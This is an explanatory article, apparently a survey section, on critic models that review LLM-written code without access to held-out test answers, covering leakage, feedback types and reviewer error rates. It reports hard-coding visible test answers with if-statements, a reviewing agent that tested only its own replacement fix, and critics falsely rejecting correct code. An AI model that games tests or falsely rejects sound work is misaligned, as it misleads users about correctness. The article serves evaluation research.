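# Critic models that review and repair LLM-written code without seeing the held-out answers

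## The parts of the loop and what each one may see

Language models often get the first draft of a program wrong, and a common remedy is to review the code before the user gets it. One model writes a program, ordinary software runs it, a second model (or the same one under a different prompt) reads the result and points out what is wrong, and the first model tries again. After some number of rounds, software tests the program on inputs whose correct outputs neither model has seen. Such loops are common in research on code generation, and commercial coding tools contain versions of them. The final score means little if the held-out answers leak into the loop, which can easily happen because the same software usually gives the feedback and does the grading.

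The loop starts with a specification, a description of the task that is usually a paragraph of English. The coder is the language model that writes and revises the program. The critic is the model that reviews the program and names its faults; it may be the same model as the coder. The harness is the software that runs programs, passes messages between the models and stores the exam. Because model-written code is untrusted, the harness also needs to isolate the programs it runs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, ran every program in a sandbox that shielded the host machine and blocked almost all network traffic. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "harness" more broadly to include the system prompts and memory around a model. The narrower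 definition is more useful here because this section is about what each part of the loop may see.

### A small example

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, or None if there isn't one. The coder and critic both get two reference examples, each an input with its correct output: [3, 1, 2] gives 2, and [5, 5, 4] gives 4. The harness withholds four more cases from both. The coder's first draft is `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which sorts the list in ascending order and takes the second-to-last item. An obvious repair is to drop duplicates before sorting.

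| Input | Correct output | Role | `sorted(xs)[-2]` | `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | reference example | 2 | 2 |
| [5, 5, 4] | 4 | reference example | 5 (wrong) | 4 |
| [7] | None | held out | crash | crash |
| [2, 2] | None | held out | 2 (wrong) | crash |
| [-1, -3] | -3 | held out | -3 | -3 |
| [9, 8, 9] | 8 | held out | 9 (wrong) | 8 |

The harness runs the first draft on the reference examples and reports that [5, 5, 4] produced 5 where 4 was correct. This is execution feedback, the information obtained by running the program, such as error messages, traces of intermediate steps, and actual and expected outputs. Visible tests are the checks whose results the loop may use. Here they are just the two reference examples, but a loop can have others, such as the project's existing test suite. The critic infers from the incorrect output that the draft counts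 the repeated 5 twice, and advises removing duplicates. The coder makes this change, and the second draft passes both visible tests.

The second draft is still wrong, because on [7] and [2, 2] only one distinct value remains, and asking for the last but one crashes the program. A loop that stops as soon as the visible tests pass would submit this draft. A more careful critic would go back to the specification, find the words "or None if there is none", and notice that the code has no branch for that case. It could do so without seeing the held-out input [7], by static review, which means reading the code without running it. The third draft returns None when fewer than two distinct values are left, and it passes all four held-out cases.

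Approving the second draft would have been a false acceptance, which means calling wrong code correct. Objecting to the third would have been a false rejection. A verdict has no effect until the coder acts on it, so revisions need separate measures. The repair rate is the chance that a revision makes wrong code right, and the regression rate is the chance that it makes right code wrong. The alternative to repair is resampling, which means discarding the draft and drawing a new program from the coder. Any critic competes with resampling for the same computing budget.

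### Who sees what

The harness uses the four held-out tests only to score the final program, never to guide its revision. Their correct outputs (None, None, -3 and 8) are the ground truth. Anything the harness computes from those outputs, even a single pass or fail, carries information about them. If the harness sent the critic a fail result after the second draft, it would reveal that passing the two reference examples was not enough and that the critic should keep looking for bugs. A blind critic receives neither the ground truth nor anything computed from it.

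| | Specification | Code | Execution feedback | Reference examples | Held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | yes | yes | yes, directly or through the critic's comments | yes | no |
| Blind critic | yes | yes | yes, except in pure static review | yes | no |
| Harness | yes | yes | produces it | yes | yes |
| The program, while running | no | – | no | inputs only | no; inputs only, at the final scoring |

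Held-out inputs are a slightly awkward case. An input without its output is not ground truth, but showing the critic a bare [7] would be a broad hint about short lists, and the case would then be guiding revision. A strict harness therefore withholds the inputs as well, and the program meets them only when the loop is over.

The decision to stop the loop also rests on some evidence. A blind loop can stop when the visible tests pass, when the critic finds no more problems, or when the rounds run out. Oracle stopping ends the loop as soon as the program matches the ground truth, so the held-out answers determine which draft is final even though no model sees them.

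Whether a test is visible or held out depends on the harness, not the dataset. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems with three tests each, has been used both ways. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) followed earlier work and put all three tests into the prompt. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) put in one and hid the other two. On a second benchmark, C++-to-Python translation, the same paper showed the model all ten tests for each problem and let it revise until the program passed them or the turns ran out. The final score on that benchmark measures performance on visible tests, which is legitimate but different from what the MBPP result measures.

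A blind critic still sees the correct outputs of the reference examples, so those examples must stay out of the score. Le and colleagues remarked that showing a model all of MBPP's tests might occasionally lead it to hard-code them with an if-expression. In the example, that would be a function with two if statements, one returning 2 for [3, 1, 2] and the other returning 4 for [5, 5, 4]. It would pass both reference examples without implementing any general method. It would also get [7] and [2, 2] right by accident, because Python functions return None when they reach their end without a result. It would score 67% over all six cases and 50% over the four held-out cases. The second draft, which doesn't hard-code any answers, also scores 50% on the held-out cases.

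### Two kinds of held-out case

People use "held-out cases" for two quite different situations. In the first, the task is a single programming problem and the cases are hidden unit tests, like the four above. The specification is supposed to determine every output, so a critic that read it carefully enough could in principle work out each answer, and a program that fails even one test is wrong.

In the other situation, someone wants a program that processes data, such as a parser that pulls dates out of invoices or a set of rules that sorts customer emails into complaints and questions. The cases are labelled rows, perhaps a thousand emails, each with the category a person gave it. A few dozen rows serve as reference examples, the harness holds out the rest, and the score is the share of held-out rows that the program gets right. The specification rarely determines every label. An email asking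 where a late parcel is could be a complaint or a question, depending on the labeller's habits. The critic can learn those habits only from the reference examples, so the choice of examples matters much more than when the task is to find the second-largest number.

The two situations also need different scoring. The second draft scores 50% if the tests are treated as labelled rows, but zero as a solution to a programming problem, because a solution must pass every test. This difference has caused some confusion in benchmark reporting. APPS, a large collection of problems from coding websites, came with both measures. Chen, Tworek and colleagues explain that its creators reported the share of tests passed only to reduce noise in the measurements, because so few programs at the time passed every test.

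### The final score and pass@k

The usual score for programming problems is pass@k, which is based on running programs rather than comparing their text with a reference solution. Text similarity is a poor guide to correctness. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on a standard measure of word overlap with the reference solution. They built HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a program as correct when it passed its problem's tests.

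Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k programs drawn from the model is correct. Drawing exactly k programs and checking whether any passes gives a noisy estimate, so the paper drew a larger number n for each problem (200, with k up to 100), counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no correct one. If a coder writes five programs for the second-largest task and two are correct, pass@1 is 2/5, or 0.4. For pass@2 there are ten possible pairs, three of them contain no correct program, and the result is 0.7. The tempting shortcut of treating the draws as independent, 1 − (1 − 0.4)², gives 0.64, and the paper shows that this shortcut is biased. The estimator remains in use: *CodeForge-MA* (2026),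 on a multi-agent system for generating code in several programming languages, applies it with hidden unit tests.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues point out that when k is above 1, pass@k is also the score from letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k programs. Someone who needs a working program has no such oracle. Their strongest model in 2021 solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one program per problem. With 100 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems, but submitting the program the model gave the highest average probability solved only 44.5%.

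Visible tests help a loop choose which program to submit, but not as well as the held-out tests would. Le and colleagues drew 1,000 programs for each APPS problem, and for 20.98% of the problems at least one was correct. When they had to submit a single program and used the example tests in the problem statement as a filter, the figure fell to 8.48%. The models and percentages are long out of date, but a blind loop at any level of skill still has to choose one program without the answers. Its score is therefore a pass@1, taken on the final draft. A five-round loop that claims success if any of its five drafts passes is using the held-out answers to choose among them.

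### Where the loop came from

CodeRL, released by Salesforce Research in 2022, already had a critic, a small neural network trained on test results to estimate how likely a program was to pass. This critic wrote no comments. For each new problem, the system ran its candidate programs on the example tests. If all of them failed, the critic picked the most promising ones, and a separate repair model received these along with the error type and the compiler's message. Le and colleagues allowed at most one round of repair.

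Systems that criticise in words appeared in 2023. Chen, Wang and Qu credit two of them, Self-Refine and Reflexion, with establishing the cycle of generating, criticising and revising. Reflexion also kept a memory of its earlier self-criticism. Self-Debug, by Chen, Lin and colleagues, followed in April. It used one model, prompted with a few worked examples and given no further training, to write the program, explain it and produce a feedback message. The loop ended when the model declared the program correct in that message or the turns ran out. In one variant, the model also narrated the program's execution line by line. It generated this narration without access to the real intermediate values, so the narration does not count as execution feedback.

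Later designs mostly moved away from intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer with no outside evidence. Almost every new system in the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu ties its criticism to an external signal such as execution. Some also separate the jobs that Self-Debug gave to one model. *ExecuGraph* (2026) describes a system for writing backend code in which a reviewer reads the program and can only advise, while an evaluator runs it and alone decides whether to accept it. The reviewer has no veto because it would sometimes reject correct code.

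Google brought the idea to a commercial tool in August 2025, when it added a critic to Jules, its coding agent. *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes a critic that read each finished patch and its description in a single pass, flagged problems without fixing them, and read the revised patch again until it had nothing left to flag. The first version could not call tools, so it was a static reviewer. One sample comment in the announcement, "Output matches expected cases but fails on unseen inputs," would apply to the second draft above. In November 2026, *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent* (Hale, 2026) reported that Google had decided to close Jules, less than two years after its launch.

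GitHub's Copilot agent is a current product that works similarly. According to GitHub (2026), it runs an automated code review on its own changes and revises them before it opens a pull request, where a person decides whether to merge the code. It also runs the project's existing tests (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools*, 2026), so it gets execution feedback as well as the reviewer's comments. When a developer asks for new code, there is usually no file of correct answers, so the critic works without seeing one even if nobody designed it that way.

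## Turning execution errors and reference examples into feedback

After running a draft, the harness can send the critic a compile error, a crash trace, a failed example with its expected and actual outputs, the number of tests passed, or a timeout notice. Some of these narrow the search for the fault much more than others. A crash trace often shows the faulty line, but when the program gives a wrong answer, the critic has to work backwards from the output to the code. Most failures that remain after a few rounds of repair are wrong answers.

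### What each message locates

A compile error means the program never ran. The message gives a line, usually a symbol, and the language rule the code breaks. If the coder had written `sorted(xs)[-2`, Python would have flagged the unclosed bracket. Stricter languages catch more errors at this stage. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) studied programs that seven models wrote for contest problems in four languages. Of the 52,669 programs that failed to compile, 23,416 were in Rust, which has especially strict compile-time checks.

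A compile error doesn't show whether the program would work correctly once it compiled. It may also add little to what a model can find by reading the code. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache et al., 2026) had GPT-4o-mini plant a compile error in each of 50 Java programs and then asked the same model to repair them. It fixed 47 with the compiler's message and 46 with only "The code is wrong. Please fix it." Nearly all of the errors were syntax errors, which are easy to spot without help.

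A crash leaves a traceback, which lists the calls in progress, the line where execution stopped and the type of error. In the running example, the second draft would raise an IndexError on [7] at the expression that takes the second-to-last item. The mistake may be earlier, where the program first computed a bad value, but it is usually close by. The traceback doesn't show the correct output, however. Whether a one-item list should give None, the item itself or an error depends on the specification.

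A failed example gives the input, the expected output and the actual output, so the critic can see what the program should have done, but not which line went wrong. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, explain this with an older account of how faults become visible. The program has to execute the faulty line, the line has to corrupt some value, and the corrupted value has to reach the output. A crash usually happens at the second step, near the fault. A wrong answer appears only after the third, and the traceback then points to the test line that made the comparison, wherever the fault is.

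The first draft passes one of two tests. The harness can use this pass count to choose between drafts, but the count alone doesn't identify the failing test or the fault. It also stays the same if a revision fixes one test and breaks another.

A timeout gives the critic even less information, because there is no output to compare. The program may be stuck in an infinite loop, which a one-line change could fix, or it may use a correct method that is too slow, which calls for a different program. Input size helps to distinguish the two, since a program that hangs on a three-item list is almost certainly stuck in a loop. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) found that on complex problems models often failed to find an efficient algorithm and their programs timed out.

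Dou and colleagues also found, across seven models, that wrong behaviour was the most common type of bug and syntax errors the least common. After repair, wrong behaviour accounts for an even larger share of failures. Adnan and Kuhn gave four Qwen2.5 models up to five repair attempts per task, with error messages as feedback. Wrong answers made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that rely on software libraries, and 93% on LiveCodeBench, which collects recent contest problems. On HumanEval, all 40 remaining failures were wrong answers.

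### The first repair

In the running example, the critic based its advice to remove duplicates on one failed example, [5, 5, 4]. A line number would not have helped, since the first draft, `sorted(xs)[-2]`, is a single line. The critic had to trace the failing input through the code. Sorting gives [4, 5, 5], and the second-to-last item is 5. The sort and the index both worked as intended, but the result is wrong because the largest value fills the last two places. This diagnosis is consistent with the passing example, which has no repeated values, and with the specification, which asks for the second-largest *distinct* number.

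Once the revision, `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, passes both visible tests, the harness has no more failures to send. The crash on [7] would be among the easiest failures for a critic to diagnose, but the harness can only produce that traceback by running an input with fewer than two distinct values, and neither reference example has such an input. The revision also crashes on [2, 2], where the earlier code silently returned a wrong answer, and the critic doesn't see that crash either. The only clue left in the loop is the phrase about None in the specification.

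### Pointing the critic to a line

Adnan and Kuhn put the difference between these messages into numbers. They treat the fault as a single unknown line, L. If a program has 32 lines and each is equally likely to be the faulty one, finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. Write I(L; x) for the number of bits by which seeing x reduces the uncertainty about L, on average. For a fixed program and test, the full trace of values determines the output, and the output determines the pass or fail. Each step can lose information about the fault but can't add any, so

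I(L; verdict) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; trace).

A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information and usually much less. If 1,000 possible edits are equally likely to be the right one, identifying it takes about 10 bits. Trying one edit and learning that it failed leaves 999 candidates, a gain of about 0.0014 bits. A loop that gets only verdicts therefore depends almost entirely on the model's own judgment about which edit to try.

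The inequality gives an upper bound on what a trace could add, and a model may extract far less. There is still reason to expect some benefit, because without a trace the critic has to simulate the program itself. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it has only a 36% chance of getting through 50 steps without a mistake. With a trace, it can look up the recorded values instead.

Adnan and Kuhn tested this on tasks that ordinary repair had failed to fix, writing the values from a failing run into the program as comments. For the first draft above, the comment would show the sorted list [4, 5, 5] beside the code that produced it. On BigCodeBench, models resubmitted identical code in 8% of attempts, down from 28%, and the trace of the first failing test led to 299 repairs in 1,014 tasks. Traces of every failing test led to only 261, perhaps because the models attended less to longer traces.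 All of BigCodeBench's tests were visible in this setup, so these are not held-out results. Fresh samples would also have solved many of the same tasks.

On LiveCodeBench, the traces made almost no difference, even when Adnan and Kuhn counted only the public tests, whose inputs and answers the model could see. Models passed those tests on 28.5% of tasks with a trace and 27.8% without. Adnan and Kuhn suspect that contest failures more often come from a wrong algorithm or a misread problem. In those cases, a trace accurately shows what the program did, but the method itself is wrong. They did not label the causes of the failures, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

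Another approach is to predict the faulty line and show it to the coder. *FLARE* (Yao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) trains a small diagnostic model to do this, because language models tend to be less confident where they make mistakes. The diagnostic model was trained on 10,504 faulty programs, each labelled with its first wrong token. As the coder writes, it assigns a probability to each fragment of text, and FLARE multiplies the probabilities of the fragments in each name, operator or keyword to get a confidence value for that item. The diagnostic model reads the whole program with these values and scores every item, and each line takes the score of its most suspicious item. The coder then receives the top-ranked line and the results of the public tests. The hidden tests are used only for the final score.

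With GPT-4o-mini as the coder, the two kinds of evidence worked better together than apart:

| Feedback to the coder | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Execution feedback only | 50.29% | 53.77% |
| Suspicious line only | 50.86% | 50.35% |
| Both | 54.86% | 58.51% |

This makes sense if a failed example shows what went wrong and the flagged line shows where to look. But the flagged line is often not the faulty one. On 100 hand-labelled failed programs, the top-ranked line was the faulty one 67% of the time, compared with 51% when the researchers simply asked a language model. FLARE can also try a revision for each of the ten most suspicious lines and keep the one that passes the most public tests. That raised the LiveCodeBench score to 65.14% but used almost six times as many tokens, and ten independent programs reached 63.43% without any diagnosis. The method also needs the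 coder's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

Yao and colleagues inspected 418 programs that were still wrong after repair. In 253, the model could not do the reasoning or find the algorithm that the task needed, and in 88 it had misread the requirements. Pointing to a suspicious line does little to fix either problem. The missing None branch is also hard to flag this way because no existing line contains the mistake. FLARE's coder rewrites the whole program each time, so it could add the branch, but flagging a suspicious line would not prompt it to.

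### Comparing kinds of feedback

Most repair systems combine several kinds of evidence in one message. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared them separately on 572 Python tasks, each with one faulty program. Some faults came from real software projects, some came from failed model answers, and the researchers planted the rest. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, each had one attempt at a repair.

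| Feedback | What the coder received | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | test results, code-checker warnings, the bare request and the expert review | 63.6% |
| LLM-Expert | a review by a model that had the correct program | 62.9% |
| Test | failing tests, with error traces and expected outputs | 57.9% |
| Minimal | a statement that the code was wrong and a request to fix it | 53.1% |
| Compiler | warnings from pylint, which checks Python code without running it | 49.2% |
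| LLM-Skilled | a review by a model that did not have the correct program | 48.8% |

The top two rows are of little use for designing a blind critic, because the expert reviewer had the answer. The 57.9% in the test row is only a score on visible tests, because Dai and colleagues used the same tests to give feedback and to score the repair.

The reviewer without the correct program is the closest in the table to a blind critic, and it did worse than a bare request to fix the code. For example, in one benchmark case, a program passed too many arguments to a function. The traceback from the failing test identified the mismatch, and the coder removed the extra argument. The reviewer without the answer made detailed suggestions about encryption keys and compatibility, and the coder added exception handling but left the original error in place. The coder also failed to repair the program when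 given Pylint's warning about unused arguments.

This result suggests that a plausible but wrong comment can be worse than no comment. It doesn't show that blind criticism is useless, because the reviewer worked from its own reading of the code, without test results, and was GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than several of the coders it advised. Every program in the study was faulty to begin with, so the study can't show how often such comments would damage correct code.

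Lalonde and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on an earlier version of the benchmark, and test feedback again had the highest success rate in Python. The rate was 60.4% with GPT-4o, against 57.5% for the bare request, and 66.6% against 62.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Java the advantage disappeared. GPT-4o-mini repaired 41 of 50 logic errors with test feedback and 43 with the bare request, a difference well within chance. The Java tests only checked whether a condition was true, and when such a check fails, it normally reports neither the expected value nor the actual one. Test feedback in Java therefore contained little more than whether the test had passed, which may be why it didn't help.

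### A test with a placebo

Comparisons like these don't show whether the facts in a message cause the improvement, since a longer prompt or a request to try again might have the same effect. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used a placebo to separate these possibilities. The study tested three small models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many tests to the original benchmarks. It covered 290 cases, each pairing a task with a model whose eight earlier samples had all failed the public tests. For each case, the model wrote four new programs under each of five conditions. A case counted as solved under a condition if at least one of the four programs passed both the public tests and a second set that appeared in no prompt.

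| Condition | Added to the task description | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | nothing | 26 |
| Code plus facts | the failing program and up to six failed public tests, with inputs and outputs | 26 |
| Facts only | the failed tests without the program | 15 |
| Code plus placebo | the failing program and the same number of generic bullet points | 11 |
| Code only | the failing program | 8 |

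Showing a model its own failing program and telling it to write a corrected one made success less likely than resampling. Resampling solved 25 cases that the code-only prompt missed, and missed 7 that the code-only prompt solved, a net difference of 18. Adding the facts recovered all 18. Code plus facts also solved 15 more cases than code plus placebo, although the two prompts had the same code, instruction, layout and number of bullet points. The p-values for these three differences, corrected for multiple comparisons, were 0.0021, 0.00042 and 0.0041.

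İşcan suggests anchoring as one explanation for the harm, since a model that sees a wrong program may stay close to it in its next attempt. The instruction alone does not seem to be responsible. A sixth condition added the instruction to the task without any code and solved 23 cases, which is not distinguishable from the 26 solved by resampling. But the prompts with code were more than three times as long as the resampling prompts, so the study can't separate the effect of the code from the effect of length.

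The tie at 26 is also weak evidence that the two methods perform equally well, and İşcan explicitly declines to call them equivalent. Each method solved 20 cases that the other missed. The 95% interval for the difference is ±4.4 percentage points, which allows for a substantial advantage either way because each method solved only 9% of the cases.

İşcan further limits the findings to very small models, short Python functions, one prompt template per condition, and cases that ordinary sampling had already failed to solve. Each condition generated the same number of programs, but the amount of input text differed. İşcan registered the hypotheses in advance, but only in the project's own version control. The totals are also best-of-four scores, whereas a blind loop is scored on a single program.

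The placebo result is the least secure of the three. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the placebo was ahead by 2 cases, and in a follow-up on 69 cases that seemed especially favourable to feedback, code plus facts beat the placebo by only 1 case. The harm from bare failing code looks firmer, because resampling did better for every pairing of model and benchmark in the main study, though its lead in the sample of 60 was only one case. The safest reading for a harness designer is that a small model should not be given a failing program without the tests that the program failed.

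### What a few examples can pin down

A reference example rules out every program that fails it, but many wrong programs usually still pass. In the running example, a function that returns the last item of the list passes both reference examples, since [3, 1, 2] ends in 2 and [5, 5, 4] ends in 4. So does a function that subtracts one from the largest value. Each function passes one of the four held-out cases. Anyone who reads the specification can immediately reject both, but a critic that used only the examples would have no reason to prefer the intended rule.

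More examples help only if they distinguish between the rules that still fit. Adding [9, 8, 9] with the answer 8 would eliminate the last-item rule but not the subtraction rule. Adding [3, 10] with the answer 3 would eliminate both. Neither example covers lists without a second distinct value, so the specification would still be the only support for the None branch.

When the task is to label data, the specification often can't fill such gaps. Suppose one customer email in 50 is of a kind that the labeller treats unexpectedly. Thirty reference rows chosen at random will contain no such email about 55% of the time, so the critic will have no evidence that the exception exists. Choosing rows to cover different kinds of email would help, if someone knows what the kinds are.

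Programs often pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. In İşcan's study, resampling produced a program that passed the public tests in 42 cases, but only 26 of those cases had one that also passed the hidden tests. For code plus facts, the figures were 35 and 26. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from GitHub projects. Depending on the setup, 81% to 100% of the failed repairs by two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, had passed the checks that the agent chose to run. Only 48.8% of Claude Code's attempts to reproduce a bug by running code gave it feedback it could act on. It solved 64% of the tasks with unrestricted execution and 63% with execution prohibited, so for these bugs a strong model got most of what it needed from reading.

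The same kind of failure occurred in 27.8% of Adnan and Kuhn's leftover LiveCodeBench tasks, where the program passed every public test and failed only hidden ones. Their harness notified the model that a hidden test had failed, but a blind critic would not get this information.

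## How well a critic judges code it cannot run

Once a draft passes every visible test, the critic must use the specification and the code to decide whether to approve it or send it back. On a short program, reviewing the code without running it can work very well. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes how Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reviewed a faulty function for finding the greatest common divisor this way. The model traced a call on 35 and 21 to a call on 14 and 21, and found that the next call would have the same arguments again, so the function would never finish. It moved the remainder to the other argument, and the edited function returned 7. But critics can be just as specific about faults that don't exist, and the coder may then change working code.

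### Two kinds of mistake

A static review ends in a verdict, so researchers can score the critic as a classifier that sorts programs into correct and buggy. Let r be the false rejection rate, the share of correct programs that it rejects, and a the false acceptance rate, the share of buggy programs that it accepts. Neither rate depends on how common bugs are, but the number of mistakes does. If a share p of the programs is buggy, then out of 100 programs the critic wrongly rejects 100(1 − p)r and wrongly accepts 100pa. For a critic that makes each mistake 10% of the time, the counts are:

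| Buggy programs per 100 | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 68% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 10% |
| 90 | 1 | 9 | 1% |

In a repair loop, a false rejection adds another round and may lead the coder to break a working program. A false acceptance ends the loop with a wrong program that another round might have repaired. If a false acceptance does nine times as much harm as a false rejection, and the critic is equally likely to misjudge buggy and correct programs, the two kinds of mistake do equal total harm when 10 programs in 100 are buggy. When fewer are buggy, false rejections do more harm in total. A critic that suits a weak coder can therefore be too strict for a strong one, even if its error rates stay the same.

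Some teams deliberately let a critic reject some good code so that it accepts less bad code. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a model that screens machine-written patches before engineers see them. On a benchmark of engineers' own judgments, it correctly rejected 72 unacceptable patches and wrongly rejected 11 acceptable ones. The developers accepted these wrong rejections because bad patches waste reviewers' time and can make engineers distrust the whole system.

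### Six current models on short functions

In November 2026, Farrag tested six models, each from a different vendor, on 1,036 short Python and Java programs. Each program came with its written requirement, and 424 were labelled correct and 612 buggy. One prompt asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the model judged the program incorrect.

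False rejection rose from 10.6% when the prompt asked only for a verdict to 14.0% when it also asked for an explanation and 16.0% when it asked for an explanation and a fix. False acceptance barely changed, from 1.0% with the verdict-only prompt to 0.8% with the longest prompt. The longest prompt's effect on verdicts was therefore mostly to add false alarms. In 2,537 paired reviews of correct programs, 158 verdicts changed from yes to no under the longest prompt and 22 changed from no to yes.

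Many of the programs that seemed to be wrongly rejected did have defects. Farrag checked disputed programs against their requirements and found defects in 79 that the benchmarks and an initial audit of their labels had counted as correct. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate was 3.7% for the prompt that asked only for a verdict and 5.9% for the longest prompt. These rates are probably more accurate, but they may be slightly low because Farrag searched hardest for defects in programs that some model had rejected.

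At the corrected rates for the longest prompt, a critic reviewing 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, would wrongly reject 5.3 and correctly reject 9.9, so about a third of its rejections would be mistaken. With 30 buggy programs, that share falls to about an eighth. False rejections outnumber false acceptances as long as fewer than about 88% of the programs are buggy. In the batch with 10 bugs, each false acceptance would have to do about 66 times as much harm as a false rejection for the total harm from the two kinds of error to be equal.

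Individual models differed widely around these averages. On the audited labels, before the later corrections, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2% of correct programs under the longest prompt and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4%. Farrag also tested larger models from two of the vendors. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, compared with 18.4% for Qwen 3.8 Flash. One critic's false rejection rate is therefore a poor guide to another's, even when the same company makes both.

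Farrag then ran the examples printed in each requirement and showed the models the results. The critics were still blind to the held-out answers, since anyone with the requirement could run the same examples. False rejection fell by only 1.5 percentage points and false acceptance by 0.5. On the corrected labels, false rejection fell by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is probably because the printed examples seldom resolve the critic's uncertainty. For example, the second and third drafts of the second-largest function both pass their two reference examples, but only one draft is correct.

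Letting the critic run code did not eliminate false alarms either. In a smaller test on 300 Python programs, Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, run any code it chose. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix, which could not show whether the original was broken.

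### The much higher rates of the original study

Farrag's experiment replicated Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which used the same three prompts on five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models reviewed a correct program and a buggy one for each of more than 700 Python tasks. Longer prompts made them much stricter. On MBPP, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 87.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

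The table averages each study's results over its models. The second row applies the original scoring to Farrag's models, and the last two rows use Farrag's better labels and include the Java programs.

| Models and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, explain and fix | False acceptance, verdict only | False acceptance, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
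| Farrag's six, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Farrag's six, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Farrag's six, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Faulty labels explain only part of the gap, because the newer models rejected about a third as many programs even under the original scoring. Farrag can't tell how much of the rest comes from better models, the obvious explanation, and how much from changes to the sampling settings and system prompt. The longer prompt had a similar proportional effect in both studies, multiplying false rejections by 1.45 in the original and by 1.37 to 1.51 in the replication, depending on the scoring.

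Some current models still reject correct code at high rates. Farrag cites a benchmark by Mahmud (2026) in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs written in Verilog. Each model rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and all but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by their main complaint. Nearly half (48.2%) were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an input that would show it. Another 14.1% cited an invented requirement, 13.2% were complaints about boundary conditions that the code handled correctly, and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the specification. Complaints about style or speed were rare. For the correct third draft of the second-largest function, an invented requirement might be that the function should raise an error for an empty list, when the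 specified result is None.

One defence against false rejections is to require a counterexample. Jin and Chen built a filter that uses the critic's own fix to look for one. When the critic rejects a program, the harness runs the program and the proposed fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra model-generated inputs. The filter overturns the rejection if both pass and give the same outputs, or if the fix fails where the original passes. The average false rejection rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP.

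The filter used the same benchmark tests that supplied the labels, so a critic with this filter relies on the held-out answers. Farrag therefore repeated the experiment using only the examples in the requirement. On Python programs, false rejection fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, the same as with the hidden tests. Much of the filter's benefit came from comparing the two programs with each other, which requires no correct answers.

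### What the proposed fixes do

The longer prompt is more useful for showing the coder what to change, which a verdict doesn't do. When Farrag's models correctly rejected a buggy program, their fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of reviews, and in 85.1% on the Python tasks with the most thorough tests. Other models graded the explanations and marked 99.5% as having identified the planted defect.

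Jin and Chen had found much weaker diagnoses. Their models described the symptoms of a bug correctly more than 90% of the time but matched its labelled category in only 38% to 75% of cases. However, a diagnosis can be useful for repair without matching the label. In one example, a loop that counts digits stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model identified that the loop ended too early but described the fault as missing logic, whereas it was labelled as a wrong value. A coder could still have repaired the program from that explanation.

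The fixes did more damage when the critic was wrong. Of 406 edits to programs that the audit had labelled correct, 17.5% failed the tests or did not run. After Farrag removed the programs that turned out to be defective, the figure was 28.9%, but this is based on only 121 edits, with a 95% interval of 14.1% to 43.7%. At these rates, a loop that automatically applied every proposed edit to 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, would repair about 9 and break one or two.

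That is a good tradeoff, but the result probably overstates how well static review works. Most of the buggy programs contained a single planted change in a short function whose correct version appears in well-known benchmarks. The mistakes left in a strong model's own drafts are often harder to find.

### Choosing between two programs

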